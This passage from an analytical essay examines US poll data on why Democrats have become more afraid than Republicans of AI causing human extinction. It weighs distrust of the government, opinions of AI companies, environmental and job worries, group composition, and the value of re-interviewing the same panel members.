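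Democrats' lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points, while Republicans' fell by 9. Fear of extinction also changed mainly among liberals. Distrust also helps explain why Republicans were, if anything, slightly more worried about extinction while Biden was president.

The timing fits this explanation less well. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI, according to Anderson and Bishop. That gap was +18, but YouGov's gap on extinction that month was only +3.

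Between 2024 and early 2026, the party gap in distrust of the government rose by 29 points and YouGov's gap on extinction rose by 12, or roughly 0.4 points for each point added to the distrust gap. At that rate, a distrust gap of +18 should have come with an extinction gap of about +11. YouGov's reading was 8 points lower, which fits the distrust explanation poorly, though the difference is within the margin of error of 10. People may also need time to connect their distrust of a new government with a danger they rarely think about.

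Democrats' distrust depends on who regulates. In the same March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States to do so. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

Democrats may also fear how the government will use AI. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 29% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. For the military, the figures were 47% and 77%. Someone who fears that a reckless president will put AI in charge of weapons can be concerned about AI ending the human race without believing that AI will escape human control.

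### Trump's AI policy

By September 2026, most Democrats disapproved of Trump's AI policy, but many Republicans had no opinion of it. In the *Trump and AI* poll of likely voters, 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy and 86% disapproved. Among Republicans, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Those same Republicans did have opinions of his presidency as a whole, which 77% approved of and 23% didn't.

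This difference could help explain why liberals' fear rose while conservatives' barely changed. Distrust of Trump gave Democrats a strong reason to worry. Republicans' support for him gave them only a weak reason to relax, because 28% of them thought he put safety ahead of innovation and 42% thought he put innovation first.

The published results don't name a pollster. Their layout and sample description are almost identical to those of the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which suggests a connection with the institute. But *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, has much the same layout, so the format may belong to a firm that works for several groups.

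Other polls support its main finding. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported in September that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23% thought he had handled it well. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 52% disapproved of his handling of AI in early October and 33% approved.

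If distrust of the party in power explains the gap, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president. It might not reverse completely, because Americans who distrust Trump on AI don't necessarily trust Democrats. Navigator Research found that 32% trusted Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and Republicans more, while 44% trusted neither or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), voters split almost evenly on which party would handle AI better, with 51% choosing Democrats and 46% Republicans.

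Fear could also cause distrust. A Democrat who became frightened of AI in 2025 might have lost confidence in the government because Trump was removing safety rules. But fear of AI can't fully explain the reversal in trust, which happened within two months of the inauguration, before any clear partisan gap on extinction appeared.

### AI companies and Trump

Democrats may have come to see AI as the product of companies allied with Trump. Someone who thinks OpenAI is using its friends in Washington to avoid regulation has more reason to expect its technology to cause a disaster. In a Morning Consult poll covered in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 49% of registered voters thought Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the poll.

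The companies' reputations have split along party lines. Axios (2026) and The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) both report that OpenAI's partisan gap grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026, with Republicans rating it higher. These are points on a reputation scale, although The Washington Times called them percentage points. The 12-point gap is large compared with the average gap of 2.3 points among the ten highest-rated companies.

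Anthropic's gap was 1 point, but there was no earlier score to compare it with. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

The contrast with OpenAI suggests that Democrats haven't turned against every AI company. It is weaker evidence that they judge a company by its relationship with Trump. If only that relationship mattered, Anthropic should have been much more popular with Democrats than with Republicans, since the administration had told federal agencies to stop using its products. Perhaps Republicans rate AI companies higher in general but marked Anthropic down for its quarrel with Trump, and the two effects cancelled out.

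A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had a good reputation with both parties. It ranked 15th out of 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios notes that AI companies with smaller partisan gaps generally had higher scores.

Many Americans also know little about these companies. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. Even in October, a few weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, 83% told Navigator Research they weren't familiar with him, and 65% weren't familiar with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Researchers at Caltech found that awareness of some AI companies differs significantly between the parties. People with an opinion of Anthropic may therefore not be typical of their party.

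Elon Musk is much better known, and he divides the parties far more. In Navigator's October survey, 36% of Americans viewed him favourably and 56% unfavourably, but among Republicans his favourable rating exceeded his unfavourable one by 31 points. He is an obvious link between Trump and AI. But he also backed Amodei's warning, so Republicans who admire him have reasons both to like AI and to worry about it.

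Distrust of the companies has grown among Democrats, but changes in distrust don't match changes in fear of extinction very well. From 2024 to 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the companies rose 6 points among Democrats and fell 7 points among Republicans, while fear of extinction rose a lot in one party and hardly changed in the other.

Distrust of AI companies doesn't explain independents' fears well either. In Demand Progress' November 2025 poll, 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. If this distrust drove fear of extinction, independents should have been nearly as afraid as Democrats. But when YouGov asked a few months later about a technology ending the human race, independents were closer to Republicans.

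Distrusting AI companies can make people less afraid of extinction. Several heads of these companies have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and a Democrat who thinks they exaggerate to attract investors may dismiss the warning. So it's unclear whether a worse opinion of OpenAI would increase fear of extinction, or by how much.

### Worries about the environment and jobs

People who already dislike AI for one reason may be quicker to believe other bad things about it, and Democrats have more reasons to dislike it. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, they were far more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effects on the environment and economic inequality.

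It is possible to work out how strong this spillover would have to be. Suppose that party affects fear of extinction only through one other worry. Then

gap on extinction = (w_D − w_R) × d

where w_D and w_R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who have the other worry, and d is how many points likelier people with that worry are to fear extinction. YouGov's gap on a technology ending humanity was 9 points, so d must be 9 divided by the difference between w_D and w_R.

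| Other worry | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | d needed for a 9-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology's effect on the environment | 75% | 39% | +36 | 25 points |
| Technology's effect on economic inequality | 70% | 44% | +26 | 35 points |
| Technology's effect on discrimination | 70% | 44% | +26 | 35 points |
| Losing work to AI | 37% | 21% | +16 | 56 points |

The last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which asked at about the same time how worried people were that they could lose their jobs or have their hours reduced because of AI.

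For worry about the environment to produce the gap by itself, about 52% of people with that worry would have to fear extinction, compared with 27% of everyone else. That difference is large, but young and old people differed by even more in April 2023. Worry about losing work can't produce the gap by itself, because that would require about 81% of people with that worry to fear extinction, compared with 25% of those without it.

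YouGov asked the same people about the environment, inequality and extinction, so it could check how closely those worries are linked. A strong link wouldn't prove that one worry caused another, since anxious people may simply have both. It would be better to test whether Democrats and Republicans with the same level of environmental concern still differ in their worry about extinction.

Republicans' other worries should also spill over into fear of AI. They were 12 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about technology's effect on moral values. If that concern raised fear of extinction as much as concern about the environment would have to in order to explain the gap, it would take 3 points off the Democrats' lead.

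The timing is a bigger problem. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the environment long before 2023, yet in 2023 the two parties were about equally afraid of extinction from AI. Something must have connected AI with the environment in people's minds since then, and the obvious candidate is data centre construction.

But Republicans also opposed data centres. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats between early spring and summer 2026. By September, 52% of Republicans were opposed and 18% in favour, according to UMass Poll. Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 42% were opposed and 25% in favour. If dislike of data centres easily led to fear of extinction, conservatives should have become more afraid too.

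However, Republicans may object for different reasons than Democrats. The reasons people gave UMass Poll included environmental damage, local disruption, higher utility bills and distrust of AI. Someone who expects a bigger electricity bill has less reason to think about human survival than someone who sees AI as a threat to the planet.

Democrats' greater worry about work may partly reflect the jobs they do. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats work in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI. In Annenberg's survey, the gap is slightly larger among people with jobs, with about 51% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans worried. The Axios Harris poll found a smaller gap on a related question, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

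Adults under 30 are also a clear case of one kind of worry about AI not spreading to the other. Between 2023 and 2025, they became slightly more worried about AI in daily life, while their fear of extinction more than halved.

### Changes in who belongs to each group

If the gap widened because people moved between groups, those who called themselves liberal in 2023 should be about as afraid now as they were then.

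Switching can't plausibly explain most of the rise in fear of AI among liberals, because almost everyone who became liberal would have to fear AI, and almost everyone who stopped being liberal would have to be unafraid of it. Slower changes in the makeup of the two groups could still explain a small part of the rise.

New adults could explain only part of the 19-point rise in concern among liberals. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, so three years of them make up roughly 5% of all adults. If they also made up 5% of liberals, they would have raised concern among liberals by at most 5 points, and only if every one of them was afraid of extinction and replaced someone who wasn't.

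Young people's fears about entry-level jobs probably explain little of the difference between the parties, though Axios suggests they contribute because young voters lean Democratic. In Axios's own figures, 42% of Generation Z said AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with between 33% and 39% of each older generation. Even if the percentage of Democrats who belong to Generation Z were 10 points higher than the percentage of Republicans who do, that would account for less than one point of the parties' 8-point gap on careers and wages.

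Education doesn't seem to explain the gap. Graduates have become more Democratic, but an earlier Navigator Research survey found that people with degrees, white-collar jobs or household incomes above $100,000 viewed AI more favourably than others did. Republicans in that survey still viewed AI more favourably than Democrats did, so comparing people with the same education would probably slightly widen the partisan gap in general attitudes. The effect is small, at least among white voters. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 46% of white graduates and 41% of white non-graduates were optimistic about AI's development. These surveys measured general opinions of AI, and education might affect fear of extinction differently.

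AI use explains even less. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots. Frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction in YouGov's April 2023 poll. But even if all users were 20 points more concerned than non-users, a 1-point difference in use would add only 0.2 points to the partisan gap. Democrats use AI for more of their tasks at work, but Bloom and Makridis found that the parties' difference in AI use disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

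Grouping people by their 2024 vote, which can't change, gives more direct evidence that people's views changed. YouGov's gap between Harris and Trump voters grew from +2 in March 2025 to +6 in early 2026. That 4-point change is well within its margin of error, so it only weakly suggests that views changed within the two groups.

Opinions of AI can also change far too quickly for changes in party membership to be the reason, since few people switch party within a month. Navigator Research found that Republicans' net favourability towards AI (the favourable percentage minus the unfavourable one) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The 16-point rise came after Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves. If Navigator interviewed about 400 Republicans each time, the margin of error on that rise is around 14 points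 before weighting, so some of it may be due to chance.

### Following the same people

Separate polls can't tell people who changed their minds from people who changed groups, but repeated interviews with the same people can. Take 300 liberals in 2023, of whom 126 (42%) are afraid of extinction. Three years later, a new poll finds 183 out of 300 liberals (61%) afraid. There are two simple ways for this to happen:

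- **Changed minds.** The same 300 people still call themselves liberal, and 57 of them have become afraid.
- **Changed groups.** Nobody's fear has changed, but 57 unafraid people have stopped calling themselves liberal and 57 frightened moderates have started.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart if they group people by what they called themselves in the first interview. The share of original liberals who are now afraid would be 61% if people changed their minds, but still 42% if they only changed what they called themselves.

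Re-interviewing the same people would also measure the change more precisely, as it did in Annenberg's re-interviews about data centres. If 25% of the original liberals had become afraid and 6% had stopped being afraid, the net rise would be 19 points. With 300 people, the margin of error for that rise would be about 6 points before weighting, compared with about 8 for two separate samples.

YouGov already has on record the party each panel member named around November 2024, so it could group its 2026 respondents by that earlier answer. It could also re-interview some of the 20,810 adults who answered the extinction question in April 2023, if enough of them are still on its panel.

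Pew Research Center draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the same people probably answered its trust questions in both 2024 and 2026. Comparing their answers could show whether individual Democrats lost confidence in the government or whether less trusting people became Democrats, although the questions don't mention extinction. Dropout is a problem for any study that follows the same people over time. Only 40% of those who had agreed to join Pew's panel were still active in February 2026, and those who stay may follow politics more closely than those who leave.

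Interviewing the same people repeatedly could also help separate the other explanations by showing which attitude changed first. If distrust of the government makes people afraid, Democrats who have lost confidence in the government by one interview should be more likely than other Democrats to become afraid of extinction by the next. If fear causes the distrust, Democrats who are already afraid should be more likely to lose confidence later. The same comparison would work for opinions of OpenAI and worries about the environment. It would require at least three rounds of interviews, preferably including one after a change of president.
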